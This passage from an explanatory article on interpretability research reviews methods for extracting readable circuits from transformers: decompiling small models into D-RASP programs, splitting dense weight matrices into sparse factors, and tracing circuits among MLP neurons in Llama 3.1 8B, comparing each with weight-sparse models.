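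$$t_i^\top(E^\top ME)\,t_j+t_i^\top(E^\top MP)\,p_j+p_i^\top(P^\top ME)\,t_j+p_i^\top(P^\top MP)\,p_j$$

The matrix $E^\top ME$ has a row and a column for every token, so each entry shows how strongly one token attends to another. The residual channels, which have no clear meaning of their own, no longer appear. For later layers, the translation uses a separate variable for each path that information can take through the heads. The result is exact if a fixed linear function can replace each normalisation step.

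The number of paths grows extremely quickly. For the task of finding the most frequent token, a one-layer model with four heads becomes 56 lines of D-RASP, and a four-layer model with four heads per layer becomes 16,201,616. The software avoids writing out the full program and removes groups of paths first, using trainable gates similar to the switches in OpenAI's pruning. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices with standard operations such as `k == q`, which matches equal tokens. Both models end up as the same three lines:

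```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line averages the one-hot tokens over the whole input, which gives each token's share. For "a b a c", leaving out special tokens, the shares are 0.5 for "a" and 0.25 each for "b" and "c". The second line uses these shares as the scores for the answer, so the answer is "a".

The extracted sorting program is also short. At each step, a head looks for the smallest number larger than the current one, and an elementwise operation turns the result into a single choice. This is a general rule, unlike the mixture of hints that Friedman and colleagues found in their sorting program. The tasks differ, though, because the lists here contain no repeated numbers and the model writes its answer one token at a time.

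One program for nested brackets avoids the problem that made OpenAI's model fail on long lists. Like that model, it averages over all the tokens so far, but it compares the shares of opening and closing brackets with the share of the start token. The start token occurs once, so its share is inversely proportional to the input's length. The program can therefore check at any length whether fewer than four brackets are open, at least if its arithmetic is precise enough.

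### Where decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In the main experiments, the best models for eight algorithmic tasks worked on the longer inputs, and the method could decompile all eight. The method failed on the other three tasks (copying with repeated symbols, parity and binary addition). Models for 14 of 17 formal languages worked on longer inputs, and the method could decompile nine of those. In the other five, no fixed linear function could replace the normalisation steps.

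They also trained ten models with different seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. These are six of the results:

| Task | Models that worked on longer inputs | Models decompiled | Different programs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no token repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copying, no pair of tokens repeated | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
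| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The link between generalising and having a short program is strong but not exact. In the last row, the method decompiled two models that failed on longer inputs.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the method fails on some models only because they behave erratically on long inputs. They took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but poor beyond that, and tried to match them only at the lengths they handled well. Three became decompilable. For the other three, replacing the normalisation steps still eliminated almost all agreement with the original model. So a model can be accurate on its training lengths even when this method can't find a program in it.

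The largest models in these experiments had four layers and 256 channels, and each learned a single formal task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could become a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied, but they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Unlike the Transformer Program restrictions, the method doesn't limit what a model can learn, but a 90% match is a weaker guarantee than the exact conversion of Transformer Programs.

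### Splitting a dense matrix into two sparse ones

A different method brings sparse connections to an existing language model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones:

$$W\approx AB,\qquad hW\approx\sum_i (hA_{:,i})\,B_{i,:}$$

Each term is a new unit between the matrix's inputs and outputs. Unit $i$ reads some of the inputs $h$ through column $i$ of $A$ and writes to some of the outputs through row $i$ of $B$. Researchers can rank the units by their influence on a task and switch them off, as they would with neurons.

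The software fits $A$ and $B$ with a fixed number of nonzero weights. It usually minimises the error in the matrix's output on a small sample of text, so that the approximation is best for inputs the model receives. A variant that uses only the weights was tested on one GPT-2 matrix. With a quarter as many nonzero weights as the original, its product still had a relative error of 37% compared with $W$.

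Yan and colleagues tested the method on one MLP matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters, far larger than any weight-sparse transformer discussed so far. In GPT-2 Small, it needed a few thousand tokens to approach the original model's loss, whereas a transcoder and a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition needed about a million. On four tasks, its circuits also had fewer edges at the same performance. Exact factorisations with dense factors needed more edges than the sparse one, so the reduction in edges came from the sparse connections, not just from adding units in the middle.

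They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 Small. The errors accumulated, so they then trained the nonzero values further without changing which weights were zero:

| Model | Tokens used | Nonzero weights in these matrices | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 26.77 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposed GPT-2, trained further | 20.6 million | 26.77 million | 3.44 |
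| Weight-sparse model trained from scratch | 2,884 million | 26.77 million | 3.45 |

The token counts leave out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Leaving it out is fair for studying a model that already exists, but it doesn't mean that decomposition is a way to create a model with less training.

The two kinds of model had circuits of similar size on two tasks, choosing a pronoun and completing a year with a later one. On the other two tasks, removing the supposed circuit from the model trained from scratch did little harm or even helped. This comparison is a poor test of OpenAI's approach because Yan and colleagues trained the weight-sparse model themselves, without limits on its activations, and about 32% of its weights were nonzero. In the models Gao and colleagues studied, the share was often below 1%.

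The same difference in density makes the decomposed model hard to read. The MLP output matrix in the first GPT-2 experiment has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. If its decomposition has half as many nonzero weights as the original matrix (the setting for the main comparison) and about 770 units (as in another of their analyses), each unit would have about 1,500 connections on average. A neuron in Drori's sparse models reads from about 15 channels.

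The further training also changes what the circuits describe. It rewards good next-token predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2's internal steps, so the decomposed model could reach similar predictions in a different way. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the factors aren't unique and that the circuits depend on the chosen procedure. They checked the meanings of only six high-ranking units in a circuit for comparing numbers, and four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements.

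### Neurons as they already are

Building new units may not even be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that circuits made of a dense model's own MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. A single channel of that vector, like a single channel of the stream, need not mean anything. Inside the MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more natural units. Using these neurons instead of the outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

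The rest of the improvement came from a better way to rank neurons. The older method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several partly changed versions of each neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues instead use RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as a fixed linear one for the current input and needs only one gradient calculation. They tested the circuits on the original model, not this simplified version.

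The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents". When all but about 200 neurons were fixed at their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. Fixing only those 200 neurons removed nearly all of it.

They also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the groups for "capital", "Dallas", "say a capital" and "say Austin" also altered the top answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did not. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch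 the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that readable steps exist inside a dense model with more than 500 times as many nonzero weights as the largest weight-sparse model in Gao and colleagues' comparison. But the neurons in a small set don't necessarily have single meanings. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

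The connections are a bigger obstacle. In the agreement task, keeping just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb took about 100,000 edges among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. Each edge measures one neuron's influence on another for a particular input, so it may differ for the next sentence. RelP also treats the attention pattern as fixed, so its scores can't explain why a head attends where it does. The nine edges in OpenAI's string-closing circuit are single weights that stay the same for every input, and they include the key that draws attention to the opening quote.
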